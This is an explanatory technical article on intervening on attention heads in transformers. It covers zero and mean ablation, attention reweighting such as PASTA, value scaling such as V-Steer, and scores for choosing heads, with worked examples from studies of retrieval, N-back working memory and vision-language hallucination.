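# Selective and uniform interventions on attention heads in transformers

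## Attention heads and the ways to suppress or reweight them

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, contain many small units called attention heads, each of which copies information from some parts of a text to others. Researchers can change what a head does while the model is running, without retraining it, either to learn what the head contributes or to correct the model's behaviour. A uniform intervention makes the same change to every head, while a head-selective intervention changes only heads chosen using some score.

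A chatbot's system message is an instruction from its operator that should outrank anything the user types. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces its problem with a system message that asks for answers in English and a user message that asks for an answer in French. In one failure the paper traces, the model's reply begins with "Je". At the end of such prompts, where the model has to produce its first word, some heads often draw mostly on the system message and others mostly on the user's. Someone who wants English replies could weaken the French request in every head, or only in the heads where it dominates. The effect of either choice depends on how a head computes its output.

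### How a head computes its output

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which contains several heads, followed by a feed-forward block (or MLP), which processes each token position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector at each position, so at any depth that vector is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

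Inside head $h$, three learned matrices turn the residual-stream vector $x_t$ at position $t$ into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t = W_Q^h x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K^h x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V^h x_t$$

The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The values carry the information that it copies. At the last position of the prompt, $T$, the comparison is a dot product divided by the square root of $d$, the length of these vectors:

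$$s_t = \frac{q_T \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

The right-hand formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The number $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$. The head's output is then the average of the values, weighted by attention:

$$o_h = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

If one head in the chatbot puts a weight of 0.2 on the English instruction, 0.6 on the French request and 0.2 on the rest of the prompt, its output is mostly what its value matrix extracts from the French request.

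Textbook accounts of multi-head attention, including the one that Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give, stack the outputs of all $H$ heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by an output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut $W_O$ into blocks, one per head, and that the product then falls apart into a sum:

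$$\text{MHA} = W_O \begin{bmatrix} o_1 \\ \vdots \\ o_H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h \, o_h$$

The heads of a layer work independently and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can change one head alone. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses this property by setting one head's term in the sum to zero, which leaves the other heads' terms unchanged. The independence holds only within the layer. Later heads and feed-forward blocks receive a changed residual stream, so their outputs may change too.

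Because the attention block sums the heads' outputs, code that ablates a head has to zero its slice at the input to the output matrix, before the heads are mixed. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the block's final output. That slice contains part of every head's output, so zeroing it doesn't fully remove any head.

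After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at position $T$ with a vector $r_y$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary. The result, $z_y = r_y \cdot x_T^{\text{final}}$, is the token's logit, its raw score as the next token. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The final residual stream is a sum, so each logit is also a sum. If we ignore layer normalisation, a rescaling step between blocks, head $h$ directly adds $r_{\text{Je}} \cdot W_O^h o_h$ to the logit of "Je". Some methods for scoring heads start from this quantity.

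### Changing the output, the attention or the values

The bluntest intervention multiplies a head's output by a number:

$$\tilde{o}_h = \lambda \, o_h$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the head's contribution, which is called zero ablation. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, represent this with a mask variable for each head that is either 1 or 0. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the head, values above 1 amplify it, and negative values reverse the direction of its contribution. Kadem and Zheng describe an experiment on heads specialised in colour that used $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 5$.

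Instead of shrinking the output, one can swap it for another vector. Mean ablation puts in the head's average output over a set of $N$ reference inputs, and patching puts in its output on one other input $x'$:

$$\tilde{o}_h(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_h(x_i) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde{o}_h(x) = o_h(x')$$

The average keeps what the head outputs regardless of the input and removes what is specific to the current input. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) averages over all token positions of 80 test items, while *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) averages over ordinary text in one of its tests. For patching, $x'$ is usually the prompt with one thing changed, which *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) calls a counterfactual prompt. In the chatbot case, it could be the same conversation with "French" changed to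 "English" in the user's message, so that the head outputs what it would have without the conflict. Each of these replacement values, including zero, biases the measurement in a different way.

Attention reweighting works further upstream. It multiplies the attention weight on each token by a factor $m_t$ and then renormalises, that is, divides by the new total so that the weights again sum to one:

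$$\tilde{\alpha}_t = \frac{m_t \, \alpha_t}{\sum_u m_u \, \alpha_u}$$

Some methods instead add a number to the scores before the softmax. Zeng and colleagues show that the two are the same operation, because adding $\log m_t$ to a score $s_t$ multiplies its exponential by $m_t$. Setting $m_t = 0$, which adds minus infinity to the score, blocks the token completely. *Deneb-Vritra* uses this method and calls it attention knockout.

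The best-known reweighting method is PASTA, introduced by Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. The user marks the part of the prompt that matters, and the method multiplies the attention on everything else by a small constant, 0.01 in their experiments. After renormalisation, this is equivalent to multiplying the attention on the marked part by 100, but is more numerically stable. In the invented head above, marking the English instruction would raise its weight from 0.2 to about 0.96. Zhang and colleagues decided against adding a large constant to the weights of the marked tokens because that would flatten the differences among them. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes a method that instead sets a head's total attention from one group of tokens to another to a target value.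 For example, a target of 0.01 tests whether a translation model needs the link, and 0.99 tests whether strengthening it would help.

The last method leaves the attention weights alone and scales the value vectors of chosen tokens:

$$\tilde{o}_h = \sum_t \alpha_t \, (m_t \, v_t)$$

V-Steer, the method of Zeng and colleagues, by default multiplies the value vectors of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the conflicting user instruction by 0.25. The product $\alpha_t m_t$ of a token's attention weight and its multiplier acts as an effective attention weight. These products need not sum to one, so changing the multiplier at one token doesn't change the other tokens' contributions. The formula in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) multiplies a single attention weight between two positions, also without renormalising, and is equivalent for that pair of positions.

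Editing values is more practical than reweighting attention. Reweighting needs the full table of attention weights at every step of generation, and fast attention software never stores that table. The prompt's values are already cached, so they only need to be edited once. However, the edit is less precise in models with grouped-query attention, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2, because several heads share one set of keys and values, and scaling a shared value changes every head in the group. Zeng and colleagues accept this and edit the shared values whenever at least one head in the group meets their criterion.

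### Removing a head and redirecting it

These operations affect the invented head differently. The numbers below are its effective weights on the three parts of the prompt, rounded to two decimals.

| Intervention | English instruction | French request | Rest of prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Output multiplied by 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output multiplied by 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
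| Attention on French request × 0.25, renormalised | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Attention on French request blocked, renormalised | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Values of French request × 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Zero ablation removes the head, so neither the French request nor the English instruction, which the head also partly attended to, reaches the output through it. Mean ablation and patching do not fit in the table because the vector they insert does not come from this prompt, but they also remove the head's entire response to the prompt. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between replacement-based methods, which discard all the information in the original state, and modification-based methods, which keep part of it.

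Reweighting instead changes which tokens a head attends to. Elhage and colleagues explain why this can leave the rest of the head's behavior intact. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices separately determine what it takes and how it writes the result. A redirected head therefore does the same kind of copying from different tokens. Whether this helps depends on the head. A head that turns the name of a language into a push toward words of that language should push toward English once it attends to the English instruction. A head that tracks punctuation will still track punctuation, but at the wrong tokens.

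Renormalisation also means that reweighting cannot silence a head. The weights sum to one whatever the factors are, so weight taken from the French request goes to other tokens. In the table, some of it goes to the rest of the prompt, which the intervention was not meant to strengthen. Multiplying the attention on all tokens by the same factor has no effect, because renormalisation cancels the factor. Scaling all the values by the same factor, however, is identical to scaling the head's output. Value scaling can therefore redirect a head, weaken it or do some of both, depending on the factors.

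The distinction between suppressing and reweighting a head is partly one of degree. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) looks for heads that make a model comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training. It classes both adding to attention scores and partially scaling a head's output as "soft" interventions, in contrast to full ablation. Halving a head's output shrinks its contribution without changing the direction.

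### How many heads, and at which positions

Any of these changes can apply to one head, a chosen set of heads, all the heads in a layer or all the heads in the model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has 144 heads in 12 layers of 12, and a Llama model of about eight billion parameters has 1,024. In one study, Michel and colleagues masked single heads, then every head of a layer except one, then growing numbers of heads across the whole model. *Deneb-Vritra* applies knockout to every head in a window of layers and mean ablation to either one head or a full layer.

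An intervention's scope is separate from its strength. A uniform intervention can change every head slightly, while a selective one can delete five heads entirely, so comparing the two is informative only if the experimenter takes strength into account. Interventions also differ in the positions they affect, so two papers that report removing the same head may have removed different things. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* ablates a head at every position in the text, which also blocks information that the head writes at an early token and a later layer reads from there. Its patching experiments change only the final position, so they don't block this indirect route. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also intervenes at the last position of the prompt.

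### From attention maps to interventions

According to Kadem and Zheng, early studies of attention heads plotted attention weights as maps from token to token, found heads that seemed to link verbs to their objects or pronouns to their referents, and often took these maps as explanations of what the model was doing. In 2019, Jain and Wallace objected that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith objected that heavily attended tokens often mattered little to the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded that year by distinguishing plausibility, whether an explanation makes sense to a human reader, from faithfulness, whether it matches what the model computes. Kadem and Zheng hold that only an intervention can settle whether an explanation is faithful. Michel and colleagues introduced masks as a simple intervention in 2019, and Elhage and colleagues'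 2021 decomposition provided the mathematics for intervening on heads.

Researchers then began to intervene on attention heads to control models as well as to explain them. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reweighted attention in a small set of heads, which they had tested one by one, to make models follow instructions better. Two methods from 2025, InstABoost by Guardieiro and colleagues and Spotlight by Venkateswaran and Contractor, reweight all heads alike, according to Zeng and colleagues. V-Steer, from 2026, selects heads using a score that it computes anew for each prompt.

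## Which heads attend to the right content

Choosing which heads to change makes sense only if heads do different things. Comparing their attention weights takes little extra compute, because the model already calculates them. Researchers have therefore built scores that measure how much of a head's attention falls on relevant material, such as the sentence that answers a question or the object in a picture.

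### Heads that copy the answer

The earliest of these scores comes from the needle-in-a-haystack test. Experimenters put a short sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text and ask a question that only this sentence answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, recorded each head's most-attended token at every step of the answer. A head gets credit for a step if that token lies inside the needle and is also the token that the model is producing. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies in this sense, then

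$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", with each word a single token, and one head behaves as follows.

| Token produced | Head's most-attended token | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | yes |
| a | "a" elsewhere in the text | no |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | yes |
| in | "sandwich" in the needle | no |
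| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | yes |
| Park | "Park" in the needle | yes |

The head's score is 4/6, or about 0.67. The fourth row gets no credit because the head attended to the wrong word in the needle. The size of the weight doesn't matter, so a head that puts 0.15 of its attention on "Park" gets full credit as long as no other token receives more.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths and 10 insertion points. Across models from four families, 45 to 73 percent of heads scored zero, and only 3 to 6 percent scored above 0.1, the cut-off for what they call a retrieval head. This cut-off is generous, since a head just above it copies about one needle token in ten. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads copied at least one needle token in every context tested, while weaker heads copied only some tokens, and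 only in some contexts.

Fine-tuning largely preserves each head's retrieval score. Across heads, scores correlate above 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, but below 0.1 between models from different families. The number of heads counted as retrieval heads depends on the score cut-off. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tuned this cut-off for each model, choosing 0.1 for Llama 3.1 and 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo 3.

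Ma and Okazaki also found signs that models differ in how far retrieval is concentrated in a few heads. They trained each model to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with its retrieval heads switched off. On a long-context benchmark with inputs of 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 46.40 to 48.68, but Qwen3 8B's only from 44.73 to 45.62. For Qwen3, switching off random heads to produce the bad answers worked slightly better, giving a score of 45.86. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between the models to Qwen3's less concentrated retrieval scores. They tested only four models, so the correlation between concentration and improvement is suggestive at best.

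Even strong retrieval heads sometimes attend to the wrong place. Wu and colleagues found that when a model copied an irrelevant sentence, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. When the model invented an answer, the same heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information. A retrieval score describes a head's average behaviour on one kind of test, so the head may behave differently on a particular prompt.

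### Heads that link a question to its passage

A passage can be relevant without containing the words of the answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measured how much attention the tokens of the question pay to the passages that hold the answer. Let $q$ be the question, $|q|$ its number of tokens, $D^*$ the tokens of the relevant passages and $\alpha^h_{i \to j}$ the attention of head $h$ from token $i$ to token $j$. Then

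$$\text{query-focused score}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} \alpha^h_{i \to j}$$

If the three tokens of the question "Which park ?" put 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 of their attention on the passage that answers it, the head's selection score is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3 = 0.3. If they put 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a distractor passage, the same formula gives 0.2 for the distractor, so the head ranks the two passages correctly. But the selection score counts only the relevant passage, so a second head with an average of 0.3 on that passage and 0.6 on the distractor would score equally well, even though it ranks the distractor higher.

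To select heads, Zhang and colleagues average the score over a small set of questions with labelled passages. In one case they used 70 examples from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. The method needs no written answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, its top 32 heads include only 8 of the copying test's top 32, and its top 64 include 32 of the copying test's top 64. Switching off the query-focused heads damaged needle retrieval more than switching off the copying heads.

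For models of this size they use 16 heads, about 1.6 percent of those in Llama 3.1 8B. Li, Li and colleagues also used the top 16 heads, in a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, in *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026). They note that the best heads may vary across tasks, so they fine-tuned the model to rank passages with the chosen heads. Fine-tuning raised the share of relevant passages in the top ten from 67.6 to 72.1 percent, averaged over four benchmarks. The results were no worse when they started from heads in the middle layers instead. Training can evidently give other heads the same function, so a high score before training does not show that a head is uniquely suited to it.

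### Reasoning steps and image regions

Reasoning models write a long draft before their final solution, and parts of the draft are often unnecessary. In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that attend mostly to the necessary parts while the model writes the solution. They studied two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1 model. They used 300 questions that the smaller model usually got right, because on hard problems even a detour that looks fruitless may contribute to the answer. They cut each draft into steps at phrases such as "Wait" and "Therefore", asked three other language models to label each step as essential or redundant, and kept only the steps on which all three agreed.

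For each head, they divided the attention that a step receives from the final solution by the step's length in tokens. They then paired every essential step with every redundant step and calculated the fraction of pairs in which the essential step scored higher. A draft with two essential and three redundant steps has six pairs, so a head that ranks five of them correctly gets 0.83. A head whose attention is unrelated to the distinction should get about 0.5.

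The best head ranked 95 percent of pairs correctly in the smaller model and 96 percent in the larger one. Only a few heads exceeded 90 percent, and most were at or below 50. Nie and colleagues call the high scorers key-focus heads and find them mainly in the middle and late layers. Combining several of them improved the ranking slightly, but adding more soon stopped helping or made it worse.

They also tested the ranking on harder problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Deleting the 30 percent of steps with the highest scores reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, while deleting the lowest-scoring 30 percent made little difference. The highly ranked steps therefore matter to the solution. The experiment does not show whether the model obtains their content through the key-focus heads, because it deleted text and did not alter the heads.

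For images, the relevant content is a region. Vision-language models divide a picture into patches and process these much like text tokens. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration*, describe reliable heads, whose attention stays on the object in question, and anomalous heads, whose attention scatters over the background. They link the anomalous heads to object hallucination, in which a model mentions things that are not in the picture. To measure how far a head drifts, they compare its attention with a consensus computed from all $H$ heads in the layer:

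$$C = \text{median}(|E_1|, \dots, |E_H|)$$

Here $E_h$ contains the attention scores of head $h$ on the image patches before the softmax. The median is less sensitive than the mean to one head with extreme scores. But because each head is compared with the others in its layer, the few heads that attended to the right object would count as anomalous if most attended to the wrong one. Taking absolute values is also a problem, because a patch with strongly negative scores in most heads enters the consensus just like a patch with strongly positive scores.

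Xu and colleagues illustrate the contrast with attention maps. Their correction raises a head's scores on the consensus regions in proportion to its deviation, and it reduced the sentence-level hallucination rate in LLaVA-1.5-7B from 53.0 to 20.4 percent. This is good evidence that the correction works on that benchmark, but weaker evidence that particular anomalous heads caused the hallucinations, because the correction can change any head that differs from the median at some patch.

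### Attention to an item and use of it

A head can attend to the right item without the model using that item, because attention weights do not determine what the head copies from it or what later layers do with the copied information.

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Long-Context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective*, gave Llama 3.1 8B short factual statements about who carried an object where, scattered through up to 64,000 tokens of filler. They mixed misleading statements with the ones needed for the answer. By a score based on attention alone, the model attended heavily to the filler even when its answer was right. They then multiplied each attention weight by the size of its gradient, which estimates how much the model's loss on the correct answer would change if that weight changed slightly. On this second measure, the statements scored far above the filler whether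 the answer was right or wrong. Much of the attention to the filler therefore seems to have had little effect on the answer. However, the gradient covers only small changes, so it cannot show what effect blocking that attention completely would have.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested the connection more directly with the N-back task from psychology. The subject sees a sequence of letters and says whether each one matches the target, which is the letter N places earlier. If the sequence is r, t, k, r and N is 2, the answer for the last r is "no match" because the target is t. The r three places back is a lure, a repetition at the wrong distance. Language models, like people, do worse as N grows and often mistake lures for matches.

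These errors have two possible explanations. The model's attention may be too blurred to pick out the target from its neighbours, in which case sharpening it should help. Or attention may reach the target but the content of other letters interferes with the decision, in which case removing that content should help more. Gong compared the two explanations in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The prompt showed three solved sequences and then a new one, and supplied the correct answers for all earlier letters so that mistakes could not accumulate.

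Gong identified the heads important to the task by patching between sequences that differed only in the target letter. He counted the top five heads as on target if the target's line of the prompt received at least as much attention as either neighbouring line. When models correctly reported a match, these heads were on target in about 90 percent of trials. When models missed a match, attention had usually still reached the right letter, as the heads were off target in only 16, 7 and 8 percent of cases for N = 2, 3 and 4.

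The model's errors arose after its heads had attended to the right content. Gong trained a classifier to read the answer from the heads' outputs. In 41 to 57 percent of errors, the heads attended to the right content but their outputs already indicated the wrong answer. In another 27 to 43 percent, the outputs indicated the right answer but later layers did not preserve it.

In 91 to 96 percent of false alarms on lures, by contrast, a neighbouring line, typically the lure's, received more attention than the target. Gong explains that these heads attend to wherever the current letter appeared before, which on a lure trial is the lure. For the same reason, the heads focused on the target in only about 25 percent of the non-matches that the models answered correctly. Attention to the target is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct answer.

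Even on lure trials, the models had computed the information they needed. A linear classifier trained on the residual stream separated matches from lures almost perfectly at the best depth, for both N = 2 and N = 3. It correctly classified 95 percent of the lures that the models had misclassified as matches at N = 2, and 86 percent at N = 3. The models' own answers separated matches from lures only slightly better than chance.

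Gong then sharpened attention by dividing the scores of the three most important heads by a temperature $\tau$ below 1 before the softmax, which raises each attention weight to the power $1/\tau$ and renormalises. With $\tau = 0.67$, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 become about 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14. To remove interference, he located the directions in the residual stream that encode which letter an item is, and halved the component along them for every earlier item except the target. The table gives median effects on $d'$, which measures how well a model's responses separate matches from non-matches and is zero at chance.

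| Intervention | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three heads ($\tau = 0.67$) | +0.05 |
| Flatten the three heads ($\tau = 2$) | −0.32 |
| Halve the letter content of the other items | +0.60 |
| Remove random directions of equal number | −0.03 |
| Remove the letter content of the target | −1.54 |

Halving the other items' letter content helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. The effect grew with model size, and in the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, $d'$ at N = 3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38. The identified heads, however, mattered less in larger models.

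Part of the contrast has a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose a head puts at least $1 - \epsilon$ of its attention on the target. If $w$ is the direction in which the model reads its decision, the other items can contribute at most

$$\epsilon \, \max_j |w^\top W_O v_j|$$

to the decision through that head. Sharpening can remove no more than this. The other items also affect the decision through many other heads and layers, and sharpening three heads leaves those routes open.

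However, one intervention changes three heads while the other edits the residual stream at every layer, so some of the gap between 0.05 and 0.60 may reflect how much each changes. Gong partly addresses this problem by varying the temperature of every head together. Sharpening gave the best result in only 2 of 30 combinations, while flattening did so in 19. Blurred attention therefore seems a poor explanation for these errors, at least in letter sequences of this kind. Removing other items' content can help diagnose the errors, but it is not a practical fix because it requires knowing which item is the target.

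### How far the labels carry over

Calling a head reliable or anomalous suggests that some pattern of attention is good in general. Work on hallucination often makes a similar assumption, for example that a model invents objects when it attends too little to the image. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested such assumptions head by head in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The models wrote captions and answered yes-or-no questions about objects, with the same 500 photographs used for both tasks.

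For every head, they added up the attention from each output token to the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's earlier output. To these four shares they added two more features, the ratio of text to image attention and how evenly attention was spread over the image. They then checked whether higher values of each feature went with hallucinated or faithful words.

For most features, some heads in a given model and task were positively associated with hallucination and others negatively. The overall association for image attention had opposite signs for captions and yes-or-no questions, and the layers where it was strongest differed between the two models. Averaging the heads within each layer made hallucinations harder to predict in all four combinations of model and task, most of all for captions.

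Each head has a stable pattern of attention. Wang and colleagues computed each head's average division of attention for faithful words, separately on two halves of the data, and the averages from the two halves correlated at 0.9999 or higher. Differences between heads were 98 to 853 times larger than the error in estimating them. On hallucinated words, heads departed from these averages in a repeatable way. The 10 percent of heads that departed most in one half of the data accounted for 21 to 33 percent of the total departure in the other half, compared with the 10 to 12 percent expected by chance. However, a shift in the same direction can accompany a hallucination in one head and a faithful word in another. These associations cannot establish which shifts cause errors, but they make it unlikely that one adjustment to image attention suits every head.

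Tang and colleagues, in contrast, found little benefit in singling out heads when measuring relevance. In their task with scattered statements, they compared the 30 heads whose attention retrieved the most relevant material with all heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average share of attention on each kind of text when the model answered correctly and when it answered incorrectly.

| Heads | Needed statements (right / wrong) | Misleading statements (right / wrong) | Irrelevant documents (right / wrong) |
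|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 | 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.07 / 0.17 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| All | 0.20 / 0.13 | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.71 / 0.72 |

Tang and colleagues describe the rows as nearly identical and use all heads from then on. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the gap between right and wrong answers is larger for the selected heads than for all heads: 0.10 versus 0.07 on the needed statements, and 0.10 versus 0.06 on the misleading ones. The comparison covers one model and one artificial task. It also concerns only measurement, so it is not evidence that changing all heads is safe.

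Selecting heads made a larger difference for ranking passages. Zhang and colleagues compared their selected heads with ICR, an earlier method that ranks passages by the attention of all heads. On LongMemEval, all heads of Llama 3.1 8B placed 85.3 percent of the relevant passages in the top ten, while the selected heads placed 91.8 percent. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 58.2 and 88.3 percent. The selected heads also did better on CLIPPER, a benchmark for checking claims about books, although Zhang and colleagues had chosen them using LongMemEval. The share of relevant passages in the top five rose from 95.4 to 97.0 percent in the smaller model and from 94.2 to 98.2 percent in the larger one. Selection probably mattered more here than in Tang and colleagues' result because attention unrelated to the question can change the order of individual passages within a prompt,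 while averaging over broad categories of text smooths much of it out.

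## Heads that push toward an error and heads that push against it

By changing the outputs of attention heads in both language models and vision-language models, researchers have found that some heads make a particular error more likely, while others in the same model make it less likely. Attention weights alone do not show which effect a head has.

### Questions with a false premise

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a sofa, and a user asks "What is the cat on the sofa doing?" Vision-language models often accept the premise and describe a cat. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, looked for the attention heads that cause such errors in five models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Qwen-VL, LLaVA and InternVL families. They used MMMC, a benchmark that pairs each misleading question with a neutral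 one about the same image, which in this example could be "What is on the sofa?"

To measure how strongly a model favours the false answer, they compared the log-probabilities of two single-token answers, the false one $y_h$ ("cat") and the true one $y_f$ ("dog"):

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log p(y_h \mid x) - \log p(y_f \mid x)$$

The softmax denominator is the same for both tokens, so the difference between their log probabilities equals the difference between their logits. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.2, the difference is log 3, or about 1.10.

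They then used path patching to replace one head's output on the misleading question with its output on the neutral one. The head's importance is the resulting fall in $\mathcal{L}$, averaged over 256 samples:

$$I_h = \frac{1}{256} \sum_{x} \left[ \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{misleading}}) - \mathcal{L}\left(x_{\text{misleading}};\; o_h \leftarrow o_h(x_{\text{neutral}})\right) \right]$$

If patching a head brings both probabilities to 0.4, $\mathcal{L}$ falls to zero and the head scores 1.10 on this sample. Its original output was pushing the model toward "cat", so Jiang and colleagues would call it a driving head. If patching another head changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.1, $\mathcal{L}$ rises to about 1.95, so that head scores −0.85 and is a resisting head. The labels describe a head's effect on this error, not the information it carries.

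In all five models, the driving heads had more total importance than the resisting heads, by a factor of 1.51 on average. Resisting importance was concentrated in fewer heads. The top five resisting heads held 27.2 percent of it, while the top five driving heads held 14.0 percent of driving importance. On a scale where total resisting importance is 100, combining these averages gives about 27 for the top five resisting heads and about 21 for the top five driving heads. The strongest individual heads therefore tend to resist the error, but the many weaker driving heads together outweigh them.

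The rankings were fairly stable. When Jiang and colleagues scored the heads on two separate halves of the data, on average the two lists of the top 30 driving heads overlapped by 79.6 percent, and the two lists of the top 30 resisting heads by 64.7 percent.

These scores come from changing one head at a time while the model reads the prompt. Jiang and colleagues also tested whole groups of heads by setting their outputs to zero while the model wrote its answers to 500 questions that they had not used for scoring. Removing the driving heads lowered the hallucination rate in every model, and removing the resisting heads raised it. Removing as many random heads as there were driving heads left the rate close to normal.

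They also tested whether the driving heads found on questions about objects mattered for other false premises. MMMC includes false premises about attributes, such as an object's colour, and about relations between objects. A second benchmark, SCI, substitutes objects in a similar way. The table shows hallucination rates in percent before and after removing the 30 to 64 driving heads in each model.

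| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations | SCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.83 → 22.50 | 55.35 → 48.43 | 56.87 → 47.44 | 64.00 → 48.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.51 → 25.93 | 55.66 → 44.34 | 58.76 → 55.52 | 44.60 → 39.10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.39 → 22.43 | 65.41 → 33.02 | 67.65 → 47.71 | 94.80 → 76.10 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.03 → 42.87 | 84.91 → 59.12 | 80.32 → 62.26 | 94.00 → 75.60 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.35 → 66.13 | 94.34 → 77.36 | 92.45 → 79.51 | 99.20 → 95.00 |

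The rate fell in all 20 cases, so the heads do not respond only to the wording of the object questions. But the effect varies widely, and in many cases most of the errors remain. The hallucination rate measures only whether an answer follows the false premise, as judged by another language model. An answer that avoids mentioning a cat but describes the dog wrongly would count as an improvement.

Jiang and colleagues also removed 30 driving heads and 30 resisting heads together. The hallucination rate was between the rates from removing each group alone, and was often close to or above the unmodified model's rate. Removing the resisting heads cancelled much or all of the benefit of removing the driving heads.

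Uniform suppression also weakens both groups. Suppose, in a simplified model, that the driving heads add 1.5 to $\mathcal{L}$ and the resisting heads subtract 1.0, leaving 0.5 in favour of "cat". Halving every head's contribution leaves 0.25, so the model still prefers "cat". Halving only the driving heads gives 0.75 − 1.0 = −0.25, so the model now prefers "dog". Real heads do not combine this simply, because each also affects later parts of the network. The joint ablation removed 60 heads rather than suppressing every head, but it shows that suppressing more heads can be less effective than suppressing only the driving ones.

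### Heads that copy a false number

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (January 2026) found a similar dependence on the prompt in counting. The researchers showed three models an image with $N$ objects and asked them to describe one to five more objects than it contained, for example "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three. With two to four objects in the image, the models usually gave the true number. With more than four, they mostly gave the prompt's number, and in an extreme case one described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

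To find the heads responsible, the researchers mean-ablated every head one at a time and counted how often the answer switched from the prompted number to the true one. They then removed the heads whose ablation switched the most answers together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other two models. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of answers that gave each number. The rows do not add up to 100 because some answers contained neither number.

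| Model | Heads removed | Prompted number | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | None | 42.58 | 45.68 |
| | Random | 37.80 | 48.50 |
| | Selected | 1.42 | 77.80 |
| Qwen2-VL | None | 56.51 | 37.70 |
| | Random | 54.60 | 39.00 |
| | Selected | 3.22 | 70.66 |
| Janus-Pro | None | 64.10 | 30.54 |
| | Random | 58.30 | 34.00 |
| | Selected | 10.19 | 70.90 |

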